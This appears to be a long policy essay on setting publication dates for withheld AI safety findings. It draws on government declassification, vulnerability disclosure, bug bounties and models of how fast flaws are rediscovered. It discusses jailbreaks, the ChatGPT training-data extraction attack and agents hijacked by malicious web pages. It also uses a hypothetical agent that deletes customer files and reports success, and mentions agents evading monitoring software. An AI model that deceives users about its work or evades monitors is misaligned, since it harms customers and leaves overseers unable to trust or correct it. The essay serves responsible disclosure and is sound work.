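American intelligence agencies also look for software vulnerabilities. They can report a flaw to the vendor, as Project Zero does, or keep it and use it for spying. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* is the government's procedure for choosing between the two. The White House published the procedure's current rules in November 2017.

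An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies. The board includes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA, which exploit such flaws, and the Departments of Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, which have businesses and networks to protect. It weighs how useful the flaw is for intelligence against how much damage it could do if someone else found it. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it has to reconsider every year until the flaw is disclosed, becomes public or stops mattering.

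The White House published these rules a few months after attackers exploited a Microsoft Windows flaw that the NSA had long kept secret. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used the flaw for more than five years. Someone stole the NSA's attack tool and published it, and in May 2017 attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many computers still didn't have it.

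The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023. Ten of them had come up in earlier years and the board had reconsidered them, which is some evidence that an annual review can change decisions. The office did not publish the number of flaws the government kept, so outsiders cannot calculate a renewal rate to compare with the one for patents.

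This may be because the board includes agencies that benefit from disclosure, while an agency renewing a patent secrecy order mostly answers to itself. Software flaws may also lose their value to spies faster than weapons inventions do. Agreements with foreign partners or private companies can prevent the government from disclosing a flaw, which leaves a significant gap in the process. An AI developer's nondisclosure agreement with an evaluator could create the same gap in a publication rule.

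### What happens at 25 years

President Clinton introduced automatic declassification of old records in 1995 and gave agencies five years to prepare. He and President Bush then postponed the deadline, and the rule did not take full effect until the end of 2006. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2005 Declassification Report* defended having a deadline, arguing that a classification system cannot protect today's secrets unless it keeps getting rid of "yesterday's secrets that no longer require protection."

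"Automatic" is also misleading, because agencies review many of the records before the deadline. An exemption protects particular information, which someone has to find in the files. A 1998 law also requires a page-by-page search for nuclear secrets unless the records are highly unlikely to contain any. A reviewer who finds another agency's information generally has to refer it to that agency, which then reviews it separately.

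These referrals cause much of the delay. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* explains that the National Archives has no authority to declassify other agencies' records, even when it holds them. The Archives sends a file back to the agency that created it, which may send parts of it to several more. The State Department may approve a document's release, and the CIA may then overrule it. The 2009 order created a National Declassification Center to coordinate these reviews, but in September 2026 the institute was still asking Congress to let the centre make the decisions itself.

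Agencies have far more records than their reviewers can handle. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counted the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working on declassification. Only 390 of them worked on automatic declassification, fewer than worked on freedom-of-information requests. By contrast, the Knight Institute cites 49 million decisions in 2017 to apply an existing classification to new material. There are no later totals because the agencies' data was too poor to publish. According to HSToday, the office has repeatedly warned that a mostly pen-and-paper system can't keep up with a "tsunami" of electronic records.

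The appeals panel is further behind. In the 2024 fiscal year it decided 14 appeals, closed 44 others without a ruling and received 34 new ones. About 1,200 were waiting. At that pace, the panel would need roughly 20 years to clear the backlog, even if nobody filed another appeal. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) says appellants have little idea when their cases will come up. One of the 14 decided appeals was for documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961. It was filed in 2014, judging by its case number, and the panel released all the documents.

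The panel often overturned agencies' refusals, which suggests that some of this secrecy was unnecessary. Of the 33 documents it reviewed that year, it declassified 20 in full and 6 in part. These documents aren't a fair sample of everything agencies withhold, because people presumably appeal when they think they have a good case.

In more than half the cases on the docket, an agency missed its own deadline for answering the requester. Under the August 2026 procedures, the panel can vote to return such cases to the agencies and track whether they decide them. This may be the only practical option, but it relies on the same agencies that delayed the cases.

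Public attention doesn't guarantee speed either. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, has pressed since 2021 for the release of the 9/11 Commission's interviews with senior officials. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026) reports that the government released the interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney in 2022. The interviews with Condoleezza Rice, George Tenet and several others were still secret in September 2026 and are now before the appeals panel. The board also wants a summary of the president's intelligence briefings from before the attacks. It chose the summary over the briefings because reviewing them all would involve several agencies and a large volume of sensitive material.

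The commission wanted its records released as fully as possible. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) attributes the delay to wider failures in the system, including a lack of resources.

### What carries over to AI findings

The most useful part of the 25-year rule is that secrecy ends by default. An agency that wants to keep a record secret has to seek an exemption, and a panel drawn from several agencies has to approve it. Patent secrecy orders also end by default, but the agency that wants the secrecy can renew an order by sending a notice. If an AI developer could keep a jailbreak secret for another year by emailing the evaluator, it would probably do so every year. A renewal rule needs someone other than the developer to judge the reasons for each extension, preferably someone who would gain from publication.

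Even a good default can fail if review is too slow. Government reviewers often read a document decades after its author wrote it, when the people who knew why a paragraph was sensitive have retired. An evaluator could avoid much of this review work by separating out the dangerous details while writing the report and recording why each one is dangerous. It could also settle at the start whose approval it needs, since a finding may contain confidential information from a developer, a government institute and a second company whose model has the same flaw.

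The cost of review is hard to estimate, and the government's own figures are little help. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the oversight office can't tell whether spending really changed that much. The Knight Institute proposes that agencies put a sum equal to 10% of their classification costs into declassification. An evaluator with a few dozen withheld findings has a much smaller job than the National Archives, and could reasonably review each one by hand. Review by hand would no longer be reasonable if AI tools began producing findings by the thousand, as they already do with software flaws.

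The government's timescales are the part of its system least worth copying, because the public needs to know about a model's dangers while people are using it and regulators can still act. Publishing the two pages from the invented pathogen test in 2051 would be too late for that. A very long delay may be defensible for the details of a danger that has no fix, but it makes little sense for the conclusion that a model gave dangerous help. A less famous provision of the order suits AI better: secrecy ends at an early date or event chosen when it begins. For a jailbreak, that event might be the withdrawal of the last model on which it works.

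A promise to publish after 25 years also requires an organization that will keep the records and still exist to release them. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither has existed for half that long.

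## Setting a release date for each kind of AI finding

It would be sensible to publish a jailbreak once the last vulnerable model has been withdrawn. That would be much too late to publish evidence that a model deceives its users, who need to know while they are still using it. A model's withdrawal also has little bearing on when to release a set of test questions, since evaluators may want to reuse them on the next model. For each kind of finding, the rule has to specify who can remove the danger, what counts as removing it, who confirms that, and when the withholding period starts.

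The waiting period could start when the evaluator discovers a problem, when the developer hears about it, or when the model is released. This choice can matter as much as the number of days. On 11 July 2023, a team led by Google DeepMind researchers discovered how to make ChatGPT recite passages from its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) says that the team told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing. The 90 days ended on 28 November, 140 days after the discovery. If the team had counted from the discovery, OpenAI would have had 40 days to respond.

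Counting the withholding period from the private report is usually fairer, because a developer can't fix a flaw it hasn't heard of. But Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that 36% of the 264 companies they examined that build AI products had no public channel for reporting flaws. The period should therefore start with a documented attempt to reach the company. Otherwise, a developer could delay publication by ignoring reports.

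### Ways round a model's safeguards

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, only the developer can fix a jailbreak, usually by retraining the model or adding a filter. It is harder to say when the fix is complete. Piao and colleagues found that jailbreaks were eligible flaws under only 3 of the 11 disclosure policies that mentioned them. Google explained in its policy that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible."

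The ChatGPT leak shows how much a release date can depend on the definition of "mitigated". OpenAI blocked the reported attack, and ChatGPT refused the request when reporters at 404 Media tried it after publication. Two years later, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025) described two new attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from popular commercial models. If "mitigated" had meant that no attack could extract training data, rather than only that the reported attack was blocked, the 2023 paper might still be secret.

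A jailbreak should count as fixed when the reported prompts fail and a skilled tester can't find a variation that works within an agreed time, such as a week. The evaluator should run this test, because the developer has an interest in declaring the problem solved. The two may still disagree about whether it is solved, and Project Zero stopped tying its publication dates to fixes partly because such arguments took so long. A jailbreak therefore also needs a set date, counted from the private report, on which the evaluator publishes at least the conclusion.

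### Dangerous abilities

A developer whose model gives competent help with a pathogen can filter the answers, limit who uses the model, try to train the knowledge out of it, or not release it. Filters and access limits don't remove the model's ability, so "mitigated" has to mean that people with ordinary access can no longer get the help. To confirm this, someone has to judge whether an answer would work in a laboratory, which a government testing institute or a specialist evaluator could do but most software security coordinators could not.

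The publication date for a conclusion that a model has a dangerous ability should depend on when the model is released. Until then, outsiders can't misuse the model and have few decisions to make about it. After release, regulators and customers need the information. "Release" should include early access for selected customers, since a developer could otherwise call a widely used model a preview for months. The rule also needs a fallback date, counted from the private report, in case the developer never sells the model but uses it internally, where it could still do harm.

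### Harmful or deceptive behaviour

Suppose an AI agent sometimes deletes a customer's files and reports that the job went well. Publishing this finding would give attackers little help and would let customers protect themselves at once by restricting what the agent may delete, so the case for delay is weak. The evaluator should give the developer a few weeks from the private report to check the result and prepare a response, then publish whether or not the developer has a fix. The main exception is a detailed account of how an agent evaded monitoring software, which could help someone else evade it and should wait until the developer has repaired the monitor.

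Retraining the model or monitoring it more closely usually makes the behaviour rarer without ending it, so a developer who claims to have fixed the problem should state how often the behaviour still occurs. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that reports of harmful outputs include their frequency. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March accepts reports of attackers hijacking an agent only if the attack works at least half the time. That may be a reasonable way to choose which reports to pay for, but it would be a bad definition of "fixed", since an agent that deceived its users in 40% of trials would pass.

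The evaluator should confirm the new rate with fresh scenarios, because a model trained on the original ones may behave well only in those.

### Test questions

Evaluators withhold test questions mainly to keep them out of later models' training data. The questions are not a flaw that someone can mitigate, so the natural time to publish them is when the evaluator replaces them. The evaluator can confirm the replacement without the developer's help.

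White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) set such a schedule for *LiveBench*, a general test of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month and withhold the new ones for one month, so about a sixth of the test would always be private and the whole test would be replaced in about six months. This is practical because they can build many of the questions with little effort from recent news, papers and competitions. A biology test that specialists write by hand would need a longer cycle. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) suggests a delay such as one round of evaluation, with the schedule documented in advance.

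Other test makers never publish their private test cases. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has 498 public cases, 500 that its makers say they will never release, and 672 in reserve. It also notes that 60% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models, rests on private tests or held-out answers. Outsiders can at least judge the Thai test's quality from its public cases. But given the reserve, its makers could retire the secret 500 after a few years and publish them so that others could check the old scores.

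If a test question or its model answer explains how to grow a pathogen, the evaluator should treat it like any other hazardous detail, even after the test is retired.

### Flaws shared by several developers' models

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and each company can fix only its own. The CERT Coordination Center, which introduced the 45-day rule in software security, handled such a case. According to its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), it notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. Most companies had 50 days' notice, while Meta had 38 and X had 17.

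The notice says various companies had changed their services to stop the jailbreaks. But six of the seven companies it lists gave no statement, and the seventh, DeepSeek, replied that this was an ordinary jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture, so readers couldn't tell which models were still vulnerable. The group rated the jailbreaks, on their own, as low in severity, which makes publishing on these terms easier to defend than publishing a method that produced weapons advice.

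Setting a single publication date for all the companies that share a flaw avoids two problems, provided that the coordinator notifies them on the same day. If the coordinator waits for the last company's fix, the slowest company can block publication, and if it publishes after the first fix, it exposes everyone else's users.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers and a shared system for distributing reports. In their summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel describe a coordination centre that would send reports to the affected developers, the companies that host their models, the makers of apps built on them and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set a period before publication and help handle requests to extend it. Longpre and Appel don't suggest how long the period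 should be.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FLARE-AI, a tool that lets a researcher fill in one form and send the report to dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Eight coordinated with other organisations, but they found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Recipients also said it was critical to know whether a researcher had published a flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about this on their forms. FLARE-AI could give every company the same notice, but it does not set the publication date.

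National law can complicate a shared release date. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes Chinese rules, in force since September 2021, that forbid researchers to publish details of a vulnerability before a fix is available. The rules also forbid sharing the details with foreign organisations other than the product's vendor. If they cover jailbreaks, a researcher in China could report a flaw in an American model to its developer but not to an American coordinator, and could never publish the details if the flaw was never fixed.

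### Models that anyone can download

Some developers let anyone download a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. People can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't filter their requests or cut off their access. The developer can release a safer version, but the old copies keep working. Researchers who promise to publish a jailbreak for such a model "once it is fixed" may therefore never publish it.

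Keeping a finding secret also achieves less for these models, because anyone with the weights can search for flaws unobserved or retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from downloadable models with existing techniques, but needed a new attack for ChatGPT. They told the makers of the downloadable models too, but the makers could not change copies that people already had.

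Companies that host downloadable models can stop distributing a model or add filters to the copies they run for customers, which is a good reason to include them in Longpre and Appel's scheme. A short fixed delay would give them time to act. A much longer delay would protect few people, unless hosted models share the flaw and their developers are still working on a fix.

A developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in such a model, the conclusion should be public before the weights are released, ideally early enough for governments and other experts to object. Publishing it on release day would be too late, though that may be acceptable for a model that the developer can still withdraw.

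0DIN's bounty also covers downloadable models. It allows publication once a flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models, which could happen when most people move to newer models, even if nobody fixes the old one. This condition is more realistic than waiting for a fix, but meeting it could take years, and anyone who wants the vulnerable model can keep it.

### The layers of a finding

The dates so far mostly concern conclusions, which are only one part of a finding. A finding has four *layers*, and an evaluator can release each at a different time:

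- **Existence:** the fact that someone is withholding a finding, its general subject and when more is due.
- **Conclusion:** what the evaluator found, in a sentence or two.
- **Evidence:** the support for the conclusion, such as the number of attempts, the success rate and how experts graded the answers, without the dangerous content.
- **Reproduction details:** the prompts, outputs and code that someone would need to get the same result.

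The last two can be separated, though it takes work. The release plan for *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, makes public the aggregate results, the scoring guide and prompt templates with placeholders in place of the dangerous specifics. The sensitive material stays under restricted access.

The table applies this to the invented pathogen case. The nonprofit sends its two pages to the developer on 1 March 2027, the model launches on 6 April, and the new filter passes the nonprofit's retest on 14 June. The last column gives the date that applies if the planned event never happens.

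| Layer | What the nonprofit publishes | Trigger | Date in this case | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | It is withholding a finding about biological misuse of an unreleased model | One week after the private report | 8 March 2027 | 8 March 2027 |
| Conclusion | The model, now named, gave a tester workable help with a dangerous pathogen | Launch | 6 April 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
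| Evidence | Number of attempts, success rate and expert grades | The filter passes the retest | 14 June 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Reproduction details | The rewording trick, and any parts of the answers that reviewers consider safe | Independent reviewers approve release | First review on 14 December 2027 | None; a new review each year |

The first entry leaves out the model's name, because the launch is still secret and the name would tell attackers where to look. The evidence has a final release date even if the filter never works, because a success rate reveals little about how to repeat the jailbreak. The reproduction details have no automatic release date, because the biology, like some cryptographic findings, may remain dangerous long after the jailbreak stops working. Reviewers should consider the jailbreak and the biology separately, since they could release the rewording trick and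 still withhold the answers it produced.

The conclusion's release date is the hardest for the developer to accept. The conclusion comes out on launch day, nearly ten weeks before the filter works, so the developer would be selling a model publicly reported to have helped with a pathogen. The developer can avoid this by finishing the filter before launch, which is a good reason to release the conclusion on launch day. But if the developer launches without the filter, the rule is safe only if the conclusion doesn't help attackers find the trick.

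### Publishing a conclusion without its method

Publishing a test result often doesn't help an attacker. Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4 model gave results from a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without publishing the questions. A score like that may draw attention to a model, but it doesn't show how to get past the safeguards or carry out any step of making a weapon.

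But readers learn little from it either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that the report's description of the test was too vague for readers to interpret the results. It recommends printing one example question, with dangerous parts removed if necessary. This would show readers how hard the test was and still keep the other 32 questions private.

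Revealing even the conclusion alone would have helped an attacker in the case of the ChatGPT leak. In early August 2023, while Nasr and colleagues were still preparing their report to OpenAI, several other researchers independently found the same trick, and at least one posted about it publicly. They saw ChatGPT produce strange text but, like Nasr's team at first, didn't realise that it was training data. If the team had announced in August only that ChatGPT could leak its training data, anyone who had seen the public post could have worked out the rest. The attack was also cheap, recovering more than ten thousand training examples for about $200.

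The two cases differ in what an attacker still needs. Someone who reads a bioweapons score still has to find a jailbreak and do the laboratory work, while someone who had seen ChatGPT's strange output needed only to know what it was. Before publishing, an evaluator can test how much a proposed sentence reveals by giving it to a skilled colleague who hasn't seen the finding, along with the model and a few days to work. If the colleague finds the method, the sentence is too revealing, and the evaluator should make it vaguer or delay it until the developer has fixed the problem. This test is better than guessing, but it isn't foolproof, since many more people will try after publication.

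### Which existing programmes set dates

Nasr and colleagues set a release date, and so did LiveBench, but most bug bounties that cover AI models do not. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | When publication happens |
|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, ChatGPT leak | 90 days after telling OpenAI |
| CERT Coordination Center, shared jailbreaks | 50 days after notifying most companies; its usual limit is 45 |
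| LiveBench, new test questions | After one month |
| 0DIN, flaws in applications | After up to 120 days |
| 0DIN, flaws in models | When 0DIN judges that the flaw no longer matters; no date |
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | No date stated |
| OpenAI, ordinary software flaws | By agreement, after a fix |
| Anthropic, ordinary software flaws | After Anthropic confirms in writing; no date |

OpenAI's biology bounty pays for jailbreaks that work on every one of a fixed set of dangerous questions. The nondisclosure agreement in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered even communications with the company. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants still sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the announcement gives no end date for it. OpenAI could have set an obvious one by promising to review the GPT-5.5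 findings for publication a year after testing closed on 27 July.

The rules for ordinary software flaws are somewhat looser, but they mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to stay silent until it has a fix and then agrees a timetable with them. Anthropic says in its security bounty policy of May 2026 that it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has confirmed in writing, and it sets no deadline for confirming. That would rule out announcing within a week that a finding exists. The policy lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, which is useful when several models share a flaw.

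0DIN's terms also bind the researcher. Anyone who sells 0DIN a flaw must keep the details confidential until the coordinated publication date, so a researcher who is paid for a jailbreak might never be free to describe it.

None of the arrangements with firm dates required the affected developer's permission to publish. Nasr and colleagues did not work for OpenAI, and their lead authors worked for one of its competitors. An evaluator who depends on a developer for early access is in a weaker position and would have to get the dates into the contract before testing begins.

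## How long a delay protects anyone

Google settled on 90 days mainly by judging how fast vendors could write patches. How long secrecy protects people depends instead on how soon attackers would find the same thing on their own, and on how many people could protect themselves if warned.

### A simple model of delay

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose attackers rediscover a withheld finding at a constant average rate of r times per year. The chance that they still don't know it after T years is e^(-rT).

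| Rediscovery rate | Still secret after 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 (once in ten years) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| r = 2 (twice a year) | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

In this model, publishing does harm only if attackers don't already have the finding:

*harm added by publishing at T = e^(-rT) × exposure remaining at T × damage per unit of exposure*

Silence also has a cost. If attackers have already found the flaw, they can use it on people who would have protected themselves after a warning. Meanwhile customers buy the model, and regulators make decisions about it, without knowing what the evaluator knows:

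*cost of silence = (1 - e^(-rT)) × people a warning would protect × damage per unit of exposure + cost of uninformed decisions*

It is worth keeping the secret for another day as long as publishing would add more harm than silence costs.

Suppose 1,000 companies use an AI agent, and an evaluator finds that a malicious web page can take control of it. No fix exists yet. Once attackers know the trick, each exposed company loses an average of $1,000 a day. If the companies heard about the trick, 600 would switch off the agent's web browsing at once, but the other 400 can't work without browsing.

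At r = 2, publishing on day 90 would add 0.61 × 400 × $1,000, or about $244,000, of expected damage a day. Staying silent would add 0.39 × 600 × $1,000, or about $234,000 a day, and publishing becomes the better choice at about day 93. At r = 0.1, publishing on day 90 would add $390,000 a day and staying silent only $15,000, so secrecy would remain the better choice for about five years.

Faster rediscovery is a reason for shorter delays. Attackers are more likely to know the technique already, so they learn less from publication, and companies that could have defended themselves if told are more likely to be under attack.

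The argument is much weaker if exposure stays high after the warning. If only 100 of the companies could switch off browsing, then at r = 2, publishing on day 90 would add about $550,000 a day in losses, while silence would cost $39,000 a day. Waiting until about day 420 would be better, even though attackers would probably have found the trick long before then.

If uninformed decisions cost $100,000 a day in the original example, the best publication date at r = 2 is day 65 instead of day 93. A complete fix matters more than the rediscovery rate or the cost of uninformed decisions. If the developer repairs the agent for all 1,000 companies on day 60, nobody is exposed after that, so publishing from then on does no harm at any rediscovery rate.

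The model is biased towards early publication because it assumes that once one attacker knows a trick, all of them do. In practice, a single criminal group might quietly use the trick on a few targets before publication, while thousands of people might try it afterwards.

### When the date changes what the developer does

So far, we have assumed that the deadline doesn't affect when the developer's fix arrives. Arora, Telang and Xu dropped that assumption in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their economic model, a policymaker such as CERT/CC chooses how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor, knowing the date, chooses when to release a patch. Attackers make no strategic choices. They may find the flaw during the secret period, and otherwise learn about it when the policymaker publishes it.

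Vendors typically patch later than would be best for society, because their customers bear much of the damage from a delay. Policymakers should therefore shorten the secret period to hurry vendors, sometimes so much that the patch and the disclosure come out on the same day. A longer period also doesn't always produce a better patch.

Arora and colleagues also considered users who can protect themselves without a patch, like the 600 companies that can switch off browsing. The best secret period is even shorter when there are such users, but the total damage can be higher, because their presence leaves users without a workaround worse off.

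If developers respond to deadlines in this way, the best release date for the hijacked agent finding could be well before day 93. But an earlier deadline can only speed up a fix if the developer knows how to make one.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* does model attackers' choices, in a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. In that game, disclosing a flaw by releasing an update can be the best policy only when searching for unknown flaws costs the hacker little. A high r represents roughly the same condition, so the two approaches support similar conclusions. AI has made this searching much cheaper.

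### Rediscovery rates before AI tools

The best-known measurements of r date from 2017, and they differ. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied about 200 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They checked what share of the underlying flaws outsiders had since found and made public. The share was 5.76% in a typical year, 0.87% in a typical 90-day period, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

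*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead counted duplicate reports of serious flaws in four widely used products. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the 2,679 flaws. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. Within three months of the first report, other people had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones. Both figures are more than ten times the 90-day figure from the private stockpile.

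Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. The private group kept flaws that it could turn into working attacks, and it may have searched in places or with methods that few others used. The product records contain every serious flaw reported, including many found by automated testing tools, and several people running similar tools may find the same flaw. A flaw in the private stockpile also counted as rediscovered only when it became public, while Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered even if the second report was private.

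The yearly figures are also closer than they look. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit survived for 6.9 years on average, using a constant-rate model like e^(-rT) because it fit their data best. An average life of 6.9 years means that r is about 0.145, so outsiders would find about 13% of the flaws in the first year, more than twice the 5.76% in the same study. The lower number is the median of separate yearly results for a larger set of exploits, while the survival estimate uses only the 127 with good enough dates. The 5.76% often quoted as *the* rediscovery rate is the lowest of several defensible numbers.

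A different weakness of the product records is that they mostly stop once the vendor patches a flaw, since people then have little reason to report it. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month, but the apparent drop in the rate after that may only reflect the end of reporting. The records can't be used to estimate how many more people would have found a flaw if it had stayed secret for a year. They also miss some duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, and OpenSSL's records credit only one.

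Neither study could observe attackers who found a flaw and told nobody, and those are the people r is supposed to describe.

### Signs of faster rediscovery in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a yearly rediscovery rate for 2026, but accounts from people who receive vulnerability reports suggest it has risen a lot. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the details were still secret. A month later, Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program he helps develop, had been reported more than once.

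If that third arrived within 90 days of the first report, r would be about 1.6, and if it arrived within 30 days, nearly 5. Bagnall didn't give the timing, and his fraction is one developer's impression of one project. Still, the fraction makes r = 2 plausible for flaws that AI tools can find.

Several laboratory tests help explain the duplicates. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) had models scan the same code five times. Of the 158 known flaws they found at least once, 134 turned up in all five scans. *PROBE* (2026) checked whether different models find the same bugs. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna missed in all nine attempts, and an 87% chance of finding one that Luna found every time. Luna's attempts also agreed with one another far more than with a list of bugs that humans had identified. A flaw that took unusual human insight to find may therefore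 stay secret longer than one that a popular model found.

Attackers don't need the best models either. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten fairly cheap models the source files containing real flaws that AI had discovered. Across all runs, the models found most of the flaws again, but no single run did. There were 21 flaws that every model found and 11 that none did. The test was easier than a real search because the models didn't have to work out which files to look at.

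These experiments measure the chance that a search succeeds, but r also depends on how many searches attackers make, which nobody knows. If each search has a 1% chance of success and attackers make 200 a year, r is 2.

A single average can also mislead, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose half of all withheld findings have a rate of 0.1 a year and the other half a rate of 3.9. The average is 2, but 46% of the findings would still be secret after a year, compared with 14% if they all had a rate of 2. A finding that has stayed secret for a year is probably one of the hard ones, so its age alone is weak evidence that attackers have it.

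The rate can also jump. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model released in August 2026, built working browser attacks almost as often as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. By September, anyone with enough computing power may have been able to find a flaw that only a few organisations could have found in July. An evaluator who set a one-year delay in July would have based it on a rate that lasted a few weeks.

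### Choosing a date without the numbers

All these rates are for flaws in ordinary software. Nobody has measured how quickly others rediscover jailbreaks, dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. Several people found the ChatGPT leak within about a month of the original team, but that is one case and could easily be unusual.

The other inputs are no better known. For software, someone has at least counted how often flaws lead to attacks. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and confirmed attacks on 14 of them. No comparable count exists for published jailbreaks. Exposure is also harder to define, because the potential victims of a biological jailbreak are the general public, not the model's users. And nobody has estimated the harm done when a customer or regulator makes a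 decision without a withheld finding.

Developers could partly measure how often other people find a flaw before it is published. A company that runs a model on its own servers could search its logs for a reported jailbreak and count how many other people tried it during the disclosure window. Software vendors rarely have such direct evidence. Bug bounty programs could publish how many valid reports are duplicates and how long after the first report they arrive, without describing any of the flaws.

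Until then, a rule has to work for a wide range of rates. The table compares publishing on day 90 with publishing after a year in the earlier example of the hijacked agent, assuming no fix arrives. The unit is the company-day, one day on which one company is exposed to attackers who know the trick. A plus sign means publishing on day 90 causes more exposure.

| Companies that could protect themselves | Effect of publishing early if r = 0.1 | If r = 2 |
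|---|---|---|
| 900 of 1,000 | +11,000 company-days | -161,000 |
| 600 of 1,000 | +93,000 | -78,000 |
| 100 of 1,000 | +231,000 | +59,000 |

When 900 companies could protect themselves, publishing early is a small mistake if rediscovery is slow and a large benefit if it is fast, so an evaluator who doesn't know the rate of rediscovery should publish early. When only 100 could, waiting is better at both rates. The choice depends on the rate only in the middle row. A rule should start from how many people could act on a warning, because that is usually easier to estimate than how many attackers are searching.

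It makes sense to release different parts of a finding on different dates. For example, if web pages can hijack an AI agent and switching off browsing prevents it, companies using the agent need to know both facts. A short fixed delay, perhaps 30 days, suits this warning, provided that it doesn't reveal the method. The text of the malicious page can be withheld longer, because publishing it would protect few additional people.

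The rule should also allow for evidence that arrives during the delay. If a second person reports the same trick, or the developer finds attackers using it, the evaluator should publish the warning at once and reconsider the date for the details. The evaluator should also reconsider that date if someone releases a much stronger downloadable model.

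## Findings that stay dangerous because no fix exists

When few companies could protect themselves from the hijacked AI agent, it was better to wait more than a year before publishing. A fixed 90-day deadline would have forced the evaluator to publish sooner. Any fixed deadline will sometimes pass while the finding is still dangerous.

Project Zero can tolerate the risk of publishing a flaw before it is patched because a vendor that misses its deadline usually releases a patch soon afterwards. But no vendor can change the mathematics behind a widely used form of encryption, or the biology of a toxin. A developer can try to stop its own model from explaining the danger, but another developer's model may explain it later.

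An exception for findings that have no fix would invite abuse. A developer that wanted to hide an embarrassing result could say no fix exists, and outsiders who might disagree wouldn't have seen the result.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Most secure connections on the internet depend on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in a useful amount of time. A large quantum computer could break the two most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody has built one yet. Governments and companies have therefore started moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which relies on different mathematics.

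On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing what unreleased models could do. The companies say that the weaknesses have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards set by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

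They withheld almost everything else. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government will say whether the findings weaken the mathematics or break it completely. The table sorts what was known by 7 December into the four layers of a finding.

| Layer | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
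| Existence | AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | When they found them |
| Conclusion | Post-quantum standards are unaffected, and there is no immediate threat | Which algorithms are weaker, and by how much |
| Evidence | A British official's word that the discovery is "new" and "valid" | Everything else |
| Reproduction details | Nothing | The methods |

The British official is the chief technical officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His confirmation is useful because he doesn't work for either company, but he gave no details that anyone else could check.

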